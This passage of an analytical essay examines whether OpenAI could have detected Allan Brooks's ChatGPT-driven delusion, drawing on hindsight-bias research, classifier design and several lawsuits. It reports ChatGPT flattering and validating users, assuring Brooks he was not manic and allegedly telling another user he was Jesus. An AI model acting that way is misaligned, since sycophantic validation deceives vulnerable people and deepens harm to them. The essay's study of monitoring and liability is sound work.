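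Keeping only the labels, as Phang and colleagues did, reduces the intrusion, but a label attached to a user identifier is still sensitive. A system that prompted a break and then deleted the label would be less intrusive, and an anonymous sample of replies would be even less so. The privacy objection is strongest against sending conversations to reviewers or contacting someone outside the company.

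OpenAI's policy in August 2025 fell between these extremes. If its systems detected a user planning to hurt other people, a small team read the conversation and could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had thus accepted automatic scanning and some human reading for at least one kind of danger. Privacy is a good reason not to have called Brooks's family, but a weak reason not to have shown him a different kind of reply.

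### What OpenAI deployed later

In the same August post, OpenAI admitted to a gap that closely fits Brooks's case. It wrote that if someone who hadn't slept for two nights enthusiastically told ChatGPT that they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the claim for play, and could subtly reinforce it by exploring it with curiosity. The company had focused first on acute self-harm. It also said its blocking classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

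Changes followed quickly. ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks in very long sessions by the time of that post. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and it was testing the system by the end of the month. In October it reported on an updated GPT-5, which it had developed with help from more than 170 clinicians:

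- In recent real conversations about mental health that OpenAI considered challenging, replies that fell short of its guidelines were an estimated 65% less common than with the August version of GPT-5.
- On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, an automatic grader scored 92% of the new model's replies as compliant, compared with 27% for the August version.
- Clinicians who compared replies found 39% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o.

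The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They were not judging whether a user was psychotic, so their agreement rate does not measure how accurately OpenAI detects psychosis, and neither does the 92%. The agreement rate does suggest a practical limit, because no classifier can match every specialist when they disagree about roughly a quarter of replies.

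The later deployments are decent evidence that OpenAI could have had some safeguards in place by May. It began testing distress-based routing less than four weeks after announcing it, and a break reminder requires little more than tracking time. The deployments are much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have recognized Brooks's delusion. The router and GPT-5 both arrived after his conversation, and the guidelines for responding to psychosis and mania took months of work with clinicians. Launching a system in September also doesn't show how many people like Brooks it misses.

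OpenAI continued to add detection in 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to alert. If an automatic system detects a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case before any alert goes out, aiming to do so in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason but no part of the conversation. This design answers much of the privacy objection, but it helps only people who have set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult.

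A week later, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In its tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. A version of these summaries would be valuable for delusions that develop over weeks, but OpenAI has so far limited them to those two risks.

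For delusions, the company has relied more on improving the model's replies. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a test of 77 model variants that used more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, though some still struggled with less clear-cut situations such as role-play. Better replies have a big advantage over screening because they also reach the people a classifier would miss. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.07% estimate still held, a classifier that caught 90% of true cases would miss about 70,000 people a week.

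## How knowing the outcome biases the judgment

Everyone who has judged OpenAI's handling of Brooks's conversation, including Adler, already knew that it had ended in a delusion. The warning signs look plain to a reader who knows that, but they may have been much harder to see in May 2025, among a great many other conversations whose endings nobody knew. Psychologists have studied this problem for fifty years, often with questions about negligence that closely resemble the one about OpenAI.

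### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person making it knew. The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* treats both as problems for negligence cases, where jurors should judge conduct by how reasonable it was at the time.

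Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. Someone who says the surgeon should have seen the death coming shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts that the risk was 8%, but calls the operation a bad decision only because the patient died, shows outcome bias. Telling this second person the true odds won't correct the bias.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both affect judgments about OpenAI. "Anyone could see by the third day where this was going" is a claim about what people could have predicted, so hindsight bias may exaggerate it. "OpenAI was careless not to screen conversations, because look what happened to Brooks" may be affected by outcome bias, even if the speaker agrees that nobody could have predicted his case.

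According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises because people don't realize how much an event has changed their view of the world. A reader who knows how a conversation ended therefore can't correct for that knowledge just by making an honest effort, because they can't tell how much it has affected their judgment.

### What the experiments found

The classic study of this bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Participants read accounts of unfamiliar events, such as fighting between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, that could have ended in four ways. Four groups were each told that a different ending had happened, and a fifth was told no ending. People rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, whether or not that was true. The reported ending also changed which details they considered relevant.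 Most didn't notice the effect, and they overestimated what they would have known without being told the ending.

Attempts to replicate the original paper have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the second of the paper's three experiments with 890 people and found the bias. In that experiment, people who know the ending try to answer as if they didn't, which is what a court asks of jurors. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) failed to reproduce the original result. FORRT's replication database lists two failures and one success in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The original paper's evidence is therefore weaker than its fame suggests, though later work on legal decisions offers separate evidence for the bias.

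The standard source on outcome bias is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and learned how they had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well. The first study had only 20 participants, each of whom saw several versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that study with 692 people who could not compare versions, and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

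Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision much like the one OpenAI faced, whether to pay for a precaution against an unlikely harm. In their scenario, a city must decide whether to employ a drawbridge operator in winter, when ice or debris caught under the bridge could cause a flood. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator is worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

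The researchers played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides. Some heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood. Others heard nearly the same testimony at a trial after one, with instructions to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Six of the 25 students in the hearing group (24%) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 in the trial group (57%) said the city should have done so. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one observed.

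A trial also invites people to assign blame, which might explain some of the difference. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that students at the trial gave higher estimates of the flood risk as well as harsher verdicts. They add that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who erred, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. If so, knowing about Brooks might correct some complacency about chatbots as well as distort judgments about OpenAI.

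The closest parallel to his case comes from psychotherapy. Under the *Tarasoff* decision, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents descriptions of therapists treating such patients. In one version the patient became violent, in another the patient did not, and a third omitted the outcome. People who read that the patient had become violent judged the therapist more harshly, although the treatment was the same in all three versions.

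A therapist in this position, like a company watching for delusions, has to decide from someone's words whether to intervene, knowing that most worrying conversations don't end in disaster. But the therapist is already listening to the patient, whereas OpenAI would have had to find Brooks first. Hindsight could therefore distort judgments of both how easily the company could have noticed him and how clearly his messages pointed to danger.

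Professional training only partly protects against hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan that found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence. In *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists*, 235 psychiatrists reviewed hypothetical patients with suicidal or homicidal thoughts, and half were told that a death had followed. Knowing the outcome affected their estimates of the risk but not their verdicts on whether the care had met professional standards. Their verdicts may have held steady because psychiatrists have fairly settled standards for judging a colleague's conduct. Nobody had an equally settled standard for monitoring chatbot conversations in May 2025.

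### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight does very little. In one version of the drawbridge trial, the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. With this reminder, 56.0% blamed the city, compared with 57.7% without it. Kamin and Rachlinski also review earlier studies in which urging people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers failed.

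Making people state reasons why things might have turned out differently has reduced the bias, but only in part. Just asking them to imagine alternatives may not be enough. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from an instruction given to mock jurors. Courts could also split a trial so that jurors decide about negligence before they learn the outcome, but it would be hard to hide from them that something had gone wrong.

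Anyone judging the Brooks case can use the written exercise. After reading only his first few sessions, they could write down several other ways the conversation might have gone. He might have shown the formula to a mathematician, lost interest, or turned the idea into a short story. If those endings seem believable, the early messages were weaker warnings than they appear to someone who has read to the end.

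Using an outcome is sometimes legitimate, however. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for not systematically considering what an outcome can reveal about the earlier risk. Suppose the city thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 4% or 14%. Its best estimate is 9%, just too low to justify the operator. A flood in the first winter raises the probability that the higher figure is correct from 50% to 78%, and raises the best estimate to nearly 12%. The city should now hire an operator. But anyone judging its original decision should use the 9% estimate it had at the time.

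Brooks's experience is a good reason for OpenAI to watch for delusions now, but critics need evidence that was available by May to show that it should have been watching then.

### How the ending gets into classifier results

A classifier can avoid the bias that jurors get from knowing the outcome. V1's template gives the language model only the marked message and earlier ones. If someone uses it on a reply from Brooks's second day, the model receives nothing from his third week, so the ending can't affect the label. But the people using the classifier do know the ending, and that knowledge can influence their choices and so bias the results.

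The bias begins with the choice of transcript. Adler studied this one after reading about what had happened to Brooks. Without comparing it to similar transcripts that ended well, a reader can mistake any habit common in ChatGPT's writing for a sign of what went wrong.

They also choose which classifiers' results to report. V2 has 53 classifiers, and the two widely quoted percentages come from two of them. If each classifier had an independent 5% chance of giving a startling result on an ordinary conversation, there would be about a 75% chance that at least two would do so. Someone who ran all 53 and reported the most striking results would nearly always have something to report.

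This objection to Adler is weaker than it may seem. OpenAI had written the questions before Brooks's conversation and had publicly acknowledged a sycophancy problem that spring, so unwavering agreement was an obvious thing to check. The objection would apply more strongly to an alarm built from Moore and colleagues' codes. They wrote the codes after reading logs from people who had come to harm, cut the initial 53 to 28 based partly on potential for harm and frequency in the logs, and refined the wording over three rounds. That is a sensible way to describe those logs, which was their stated aim, but an alarm built from the codes would probably do better on the same 19 logs than on new ones.

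Someone who knows the outcome can also choose an alarm threshold to fit it. If 85% of messages are flagged, an alarm set at 80% goes off, but one set at 90% does not. Choosing 80% after seeing the result doesn't show that the alarm would have worked, because nobody had a reason to prefer 80% beforehand. An average across the whole transcript also includes messages from the final days, but on the fifth day OpenAI could have calculated the average for only the first five days.

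Finally, someone has to decide which flags count as warnings. Fischhoff's participants changed their minds about which details mattered once they knew the ending, and a reader of flagged messages can easily do the same. The chatbot's enthusiasm about a thought experiment in the first session looks like the start of a delusion to a reader who knows about the tractor beam, but another reader might think the chatbot was just being pleasant about an amateur's hobby.

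The ending can also bias the classifier directly. In their study of ordinary users, Phang and colleagues gave the model a whole conversation in a single query. If someone did the same with Brooks's conversation and asked when the trouble began, his later messages about saving the world could influence the answer about his first day.

News stories about Brooks in a newer language model's training data could also bias its judgment, because the model may match the conversation to those stories from his name or his formula. Someone repeating Adler's analysis today should use a model trained before the press coverage, or at least remove the identifying details.

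### A replay that hides the ending

A fair test of whether OpenAI could have noticed in time would have to keep the ending away from both the classifier and the people using it. It could work like this:

1. Using other transcripts, choose the labels, the threshold and the exact rule for an alarm, and publish them before the test begins.
2. Collect transcripts that ended badly and a much larger number that ended well, from people with similar hours of use and similar interests. Remove names and other identifying details.
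3. Run the classifier through each transcript in order, one day at a time, with nothing from later days.
4. Give reviewers the conversations up to the day of each alarm, mixed with others in which no alarm went off. Without telling them any endings, ask whether they would step in.
5. Record the first day on which the rule fires for each person, and how many people who came to no harm it also catches.

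If the rule flags Brooks on his fourth day and also flags two of 1,000 harmless transcripts, that would strongly support the claim that OpenAI could have noticed him in time to help. If it first flags him on the nineteenth day, detection would have come too late to spare him most of the episode. If it flags him on the first day but also flags 300 of the harmless transcripts, it mostly identifies people who like talking to ChatGPT rather than people at risk.

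To measure hindsight bias, the researchers could also tell half of the reviewers how each conversation ended and compare their decisions with those of the other half, as Kamin and Rachlinski did with the flood. If 60% of the informed reviewers and 25% of the others would have stepped in on the fifth day, the 35-point difference would measure how much knowing the ending made the need to step in seem more obvious. Reviewers might recognize Brooks's case because it is now so well known, so less famous transcripts would be better for this comparison.

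Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest work is *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), which concerns one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot. Its evaluator, a Claude model, scores each user message and each reply several times independently, using only the dialogue so far, which meets the requirement to hide later messages. But the paper is a feasibility study of a different problem and does not establish how early anyone could have detected a delusion like Brooks's.

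More transcripts may become available. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes psychiatrists' interest in learning from them. Patients' logs could supply many of the cases that ended badly, but researchers would still need cases that ended well.

### Warnings that needed no hindsight

Some messages are alarming even to a reader who doesn't know what happened next. *Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Brooks's complaint to OpenAI's support staff, which he wrote to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". An employee who knew nothing else about him could have recognized the話 message as alarming on the day it arrived. The advice he got about ChatGPT's settings would have been a poor answer even if he had felt fine a week later.

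That complaint came too late to help Brooks, but some users warn the chatbot during an episode. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who alleges that weeks of conversations with ChatGPT drove him into a religious delusion. According to the report, his logs show that ChatGPT persisted even when he told it he was worried he was being delusional. A reader can see that ChatGPT should have taken that warning seriously without knowing what happened to him afterward.

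Even so, an alarm for such statements would need the same test. People also write "am I going crazy?" about lost keys and broken spreadsheets, and a replay would have to include those messages to show how often the alarm would be wrong.

OpenAI had also warned in advance, in its 2 May 2025 account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, that sycophancy could raise safety concerns "including around issues like mental health, emotional over-reliance, or risky behavior". The claim that OpenAI could foresee this general kind of harm therefore doesn't depend on hindsight. But recognizing which users sycophancy is hurting is much harder than foreseeing that it might hurt some, so hindsight bias remains a serious problem for claims that OpenAI should have recognized that Brooks was being harmed.

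## Whether the developer knew and chose not to use detection

Many critics of OpenAI say it not only foresaw a general danger but also knew what ChatGPT was doing to people like Brooks and chose not to use the tools that would have caught it. Labels on a stored transcript are poor evidence for this claim, because it is about what particular people at OpenAI saw and decided. Reporting on the company's decisions that spring is better evidence, as are several lawsuits, including two over users whose accounts OpenAI had shut down.

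### Four states behind the same flags

When someone finds flags in an old transcript, any of four things could have been true at the company while the conversation was going on:

1. No detection was running on conversations of that kind.
2. Detection was running, but nobody saw the result.
3. People saw the result and did not act.
4. People weighed whether to act and decided against it.

An employee may read an alert and do nothing because they assume a colleague will handle it, which is different from a manager reading the alert, considering whether to step in and choosing not to.

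A company can also choose not to have any detection. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought of screening conversations for delusions, or perhaps a team proposed it and managers refused because of the cost, the privacy problems or the false alarms. Brooks's conversation would have gone unscreened in both cases, but OpenAI would have chosen not to screen only if managers refused.

Adler ran the classifiers himself months later, so he would have obtained the same percentages in all four states. A reader who had put the chances of the four states at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% should not change them after seeing his results.

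### Actual and constructive knowledge

Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which is what people at a company were aware of, from constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats the company as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. Complaints often allege both. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* summarizes a suit by a stalking victim whose claims refer repeatedly to what OpenAI "knew or should have known".

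Suppose a hotel buys carbon monoxide alarms but leaves them in a storeroom, and a guest falls ill from the gas. The unused alarms are decent evidence that the manager should have known about the leak, because a careful hotel would have installed them, but they are no evidence that the manager did know.

The EmoClassifiers are a little like those alarms. They show that OpenAI had thought about emotional use of ChatGPT and could measure some of it, which makes it harder to excuse the company for not looking. But carbon monoxide alarms are made to warn people and are usually accurate, whereas OpenAI built the EmoClassifiers for research, and most of their flags for a rare condition would be wrong. To show constructive knowledge of Brooks's delusion, his lawyers would need to show that a reasonably careful company would have screened conversations in May 2025, and that the screening would have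 identified him.

Some plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew about their condition because they had told ChatGPT about it. The Straits Times reports that Michael Lines, who says ChatGPT fed his delusion that he was Jesus, makes this argument about his bipolar disorder. Brooks's lawyers make a similar argument. After Brooks recovered, ChatGPT listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies, and his lawyers take the list as a sign that OpenAI was aware of these events.

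A stored ChatGPT conversation is better treated as information that OpenAI could have found than as something it actually knew. If typing something into ChatGPT gave OpenAI actual knowledge of it, the company would know everything its hundreds of millions of users had ever typed. A court might still hold OpenAI responsible for failing to find the information, especially if ChatGPT had saved the user's diagnosis as a memory and was using it to shape replies.

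### What people at OpenAI knew in spring 2025

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest public account of OpenAI's decisions. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

They report that in March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar" as new behavior that deserved attention.

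Some of OpenAI's most senior people knew of a strange new pattern about two months before Brooks's conversation began. They learned of it from users' emails, not from a classifier. Their knowledge was general and could not have included Brooks's case, and the emails may not have shown how many other people were affected.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. This suggests that Brooks's case fits the first of the four states, in which no relevant detection was running.

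Adler said that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but if the Times account is right, there was probably no live signal about Brooks. In both accounts, nobody responsible for users' safety received a warning about him.

The Times account leaves some room for doubt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute the statement about searching to any named employee. The statement is also only about what the company was looking for. A program could still have been scoring messages in the background, including those in Brooks's conversation, perhaps to block certain replies, without anyone checking the scores to find users in distress.

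### A choice about the model

There is much better evidence that OpenAI made a choice about the model itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which employees called HH. In tests with some ChatGPT users, people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI released HH despite internal testers' doubts about its tone, then withdrew it within days and went back to GG, a version from late March.

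Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because reverting to an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Unless the company replaced GG within weeks, it generated the replies assuring Brooks that his formula was real.

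This comes close to the charge that OpenAI knew and chose not to use detection. Its leaders knew that the default model flattered people too much, and they kept it in use for its other abilities. But they were choosing between versions of a product, not deciding whether to look for users in trouble. Altman's word "annoying" also suggests he saw the flattery mainly as an irritation, although OpenAI's account of 2 May mentioned mental health.

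The same reporting strengthens the case for constructive knowledge. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own when it released HH. OpenAI's staff had argued about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

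Krueger's remark covers a very broad kind of harm, and a sycophancy test measures a model but doesn't identify individual users. Still, OpenAI had good reason to check how heavy users were doing after it received the March emails, withdrew one sycophantic model and returned to another, so it is fair to criticize the company for not looking sooner. There is no public evidence that anyone there saw Brooks's conversation in time to intervene and chose not to.

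OpenAI did learn about Brooks when he wrote to its support staff. By 24 May he had recovered enough to confront ChatGPT about the previous three weeks. *Chatbot Psychosis* reproduces only OpenAI's generic replies to him, but his lawyers quote a more candid one. They say a support agent acknowledged that what he described was serious and wrote that it "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". If the quotation is accurate, at least one employee had actual knowledge of his case while there was still time to help other users, though it was too late to prevent what happened to him.

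### Brooks's own lawsuit

Brooks is suing OpenAI and Altman for strict product liability, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. His amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), opens by alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, knowing that it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. It makes a more limited claim about detection, alleging either that OpenAI's tools were defective and failed or that "OpenAI chose not to deploy them" for conversations that reinforced delusions.

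Lawyers often plead alternatives before they have seen the other side's records, and it was honest to do so here. If the detection tools ran and failed, OpenAI may have known nothing about Brooks. If OpenAI never deployed them, someone there may have decided not to, or the idea may never have come up.

The complaint also reproduces Adler's chart, which has four labels:

| Label | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
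|---|---|
| Affirms the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

According to the caption, the percentages come from a single conversation, "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", in which ChatGPT sent Brooks more than 200 messages, and the rate of flagging varied between conversations. The percentages therefore do not describe the whole three weeks. If the other conversations had lower rates, anyone at OpenAI who looked at Brooks's average across all of them would have seen a lower figure.

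Some of Brooks's own messages are better evidence of what OpenAI could have found. Tech Justice Law Project quotes him telling ChatGPT that he was obsessed with the theory from waking until he fell asleep. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was crazy and having "some sort of mania". A reviewer could have been worried by these messages without understanding the mathematics. ChatGPT assured him that he was neither manic nor delusional.

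His case is still at an early stage. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* reports that it joined a coordinated proceeding in California's state courts, JCCP 5431, on 3 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that the request for coordination described eight of the 12 cases, five of them over deaths, and that the other four presumably joined later. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which they expect to join the same proceeding.

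Courts may have to answer some basic legal questions before they consider what the developer knew. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several that were unsettled in May, including whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability law covers products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Courts may also have to decide whether federal law shields the company from these claims and whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

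Brooks could win without proving that OpenAI knew anything about him, because strict liability for a defective design generally depends on the product, not on the company's state of mind. A verdict on that ground, or a settlement, would not resolve the charge that OpenAI knew and chose not to use detection.

### Whether the flags in the Raine case existed at the time

*Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, an amended complaint by Edelson PC, has the most detailed flag counts. The plaintiffs' son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last image Adam uploaded,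 which the family's lawyers consider plain evidence of danger, scored 0%.

If OpenAI's systems produced these scores while Raine was typing, detection was running and the company had 377 warnings. If the lawyers produced the scores after his death, they have the same limits as Adler's.

The complaint asserts that the tracking was live. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology analyzed every message and image, and that its systems followed the conversations "in real-time". But in its account of the monitoring it never explains how the lawyers obtained the scores, and several details suggest that someone calculated them later:

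- The lawyers attribute the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can also use. Anyone with the messages and images could have run them through it.
- Raine's parents had searched his devices after his death, and the complaint quotes his conversations at length.
- The same figures are in the original complaint of August 2025, as Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, shows. The lawyers therefore had them when they first sued, before they could use the case to demand OpenAI's internal records.
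- When the complaint turns to patterns across whole conversations, it becomes conditional. It says that such an analysis "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that the lawyers had no record of OpenAI performing one.

The 377 flags most likely come from the family's side running the stored conversations through the public tool. OpenAI may still have been scoring conversations live with a similar system, as the complaint alleges, but perhaps with different settings and results. The flags are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's technology could detect, but only weak evidence of what it recorded at the time.

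Even a team that received live alerts might have seen only a small fraction of the 377 flagged messages, depending on its alert threshold. More than half of them, 196, scored 50% or lower. A 50% threshold would have triggered alerts for 181 messages, and a 90% threshold for only 23. But 23 high-confidence flags on one teenager's account would be plenty to justify a closer look.

If the system gave the image a 0% score at the time, OpenAI got no warning from it at the most urgent moment, so the image can't support the family's claim that the company knew of the danger. But the score suggests that the tool was badly inadequate, at least when it scored an image without the surrounding conversation, and that supports another of the family's claims.

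The Raine complaint makes a stronger claim than Brooks's about OpenAI's motives. It alleges that the company "chose not to deploy" its ability to stop conversations about suicide or self-harm. As evidence, the lawyers cite ChatGPT's automatic refusals of requests for copyrighted lyrics and scripts. Those refusals show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse some requests, but not that anyone considered ending conversations with suicidal users and decided against it. Ending a conversation with a person in crisis also carries risks that refusing to print lyrics does not.

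The complaint's better evidence of a deliberate choice is the changes to OpenAI's published rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm in May 2024 with one to keep listening and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. Companies don't rewrite such rules by accident, so OpenAI evidently decided how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users. The new rules could have had a humane purpose, since people in distress may need someone to listen. Either way, they covered ChatGPT's replies and did not address whether staff should see a flag.

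The complaint also relies on OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI therefore knew about this weakness by August, but the statement doesn't give the date it found out. The lawyers allow that OpenAI may have learned of it in testing or in the months after GPT-4o's release. An internal document describing the weakness and dated before May 2025 would be significant for Brooks's case.

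OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI also said Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Claims Journal (2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he described reaching out to people who ignored him. Futurism quotes OpenAI attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

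These arguments are mostly about cause and blame. As reported, they don't address whether anyone at OpenAI saw a flag. The more than 100 referrals suggest that the model often responded to the danger in Raine's words, so OpenAI can hardly argue that the danger was undetectable. But suggesting a crisis line does not by itself alert anyone at the company, and OpenAI's lawyers may have counted the referrals afterwards, just as the family's side probably counted the flags.

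### When people did review an account

In two other cases there is direct evidence of what OpenAI did at the time. The first is a stalking victim's suit, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). It alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues.

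Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding its decision. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, and restored it.

Doe doesn't have his chat logs, but she knows about these events because he blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI. The complaint quotes the company's messages. If the quotations are accurate, they come much closer to showing actual knowledge than a reanalysis could. A system flagged the account, OpenAI said it had reviewed the flag, and the company then reversed the ban. Doe alleges that a human reviewer made that decision, which is plausible but unproven.

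What the reviewer knew is much less certain. The complaint says in its opening pages that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer restored it. Doe's evidence for the title is a screenshot the man sent her on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the account was restored, and elsewhere the complaint cites it as a sign that he became more dangerous after OpenAI let him back. The title may not have been in the account when the reviewer restored it.

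The reviewer may also have checked only for weapons, a narrower question than the one Doe's lawyers raise. The man was producing papers about mass suffocation in the womb, which a weapons classifier could conceivably have flagged by mistake. In that case, the reviewer might reasonably have lifted the ban without noticing that he was delusional. Doe's lawyers argue that the man's arrest in January 2026, on charges including bomb threats, confirms that the ban was right. That argument relies on hindsight, because the reviewer had to decide in August.

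OpenAI has less excuse for what it allegedly did next. Within days of getting his account back, the man sent its Trust and Safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name, and told the team he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. The team treated the matter as a login problem. In November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and said ChatGPT was feeding his delusions. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she never heard from it again. If that is true, employees had the information without needing a classifier and did not act.

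The second case concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then died by suicide. Infobae reports that in June 2025 OpenAI closed an account attributed to Van Rootselaar for violating its rules on violent content, but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar later used ChatGPT through a second account. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and Altman.

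OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, which is an "imminent and credible" risk. The Straits Times reports that mental health experts help the company assess borderline cases. Unless a program made the whole decision, this looks like the fourth state, in which people had the material, considered a further step and declined to take it. OpenAI did not ignore the conversations, since it closed the account because of what it found.

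The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have done more. The attack came about eight months after the company closed the account, so the danger may well not have looked imminent in June 2025. It is harder to judge whether the danger looked credible without reading the messages. Altman published a letter in April 2026 regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities, but the letter doesn't establish what staff believed when they decided not to alert them.

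In November 2026 OpenAI made a different argument to the federal court in California. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company said it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. That duty developed from the *Tarasoff* decision. The argument concerns what the law required of OpenAI, so the company could win on it even if employees had read every message and understood the danger.

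On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. In the complaints, she allowed the parties to redact only operational instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and the rest is due in the public record on 8 December. The parties still have to negotiate redactions to the exhibit containing the full logs. Once the chats are public, readers will be able to judge how credible the threat looked, but they won't learn from the chats alone who at OpenAI read them or how those people reached their decision.

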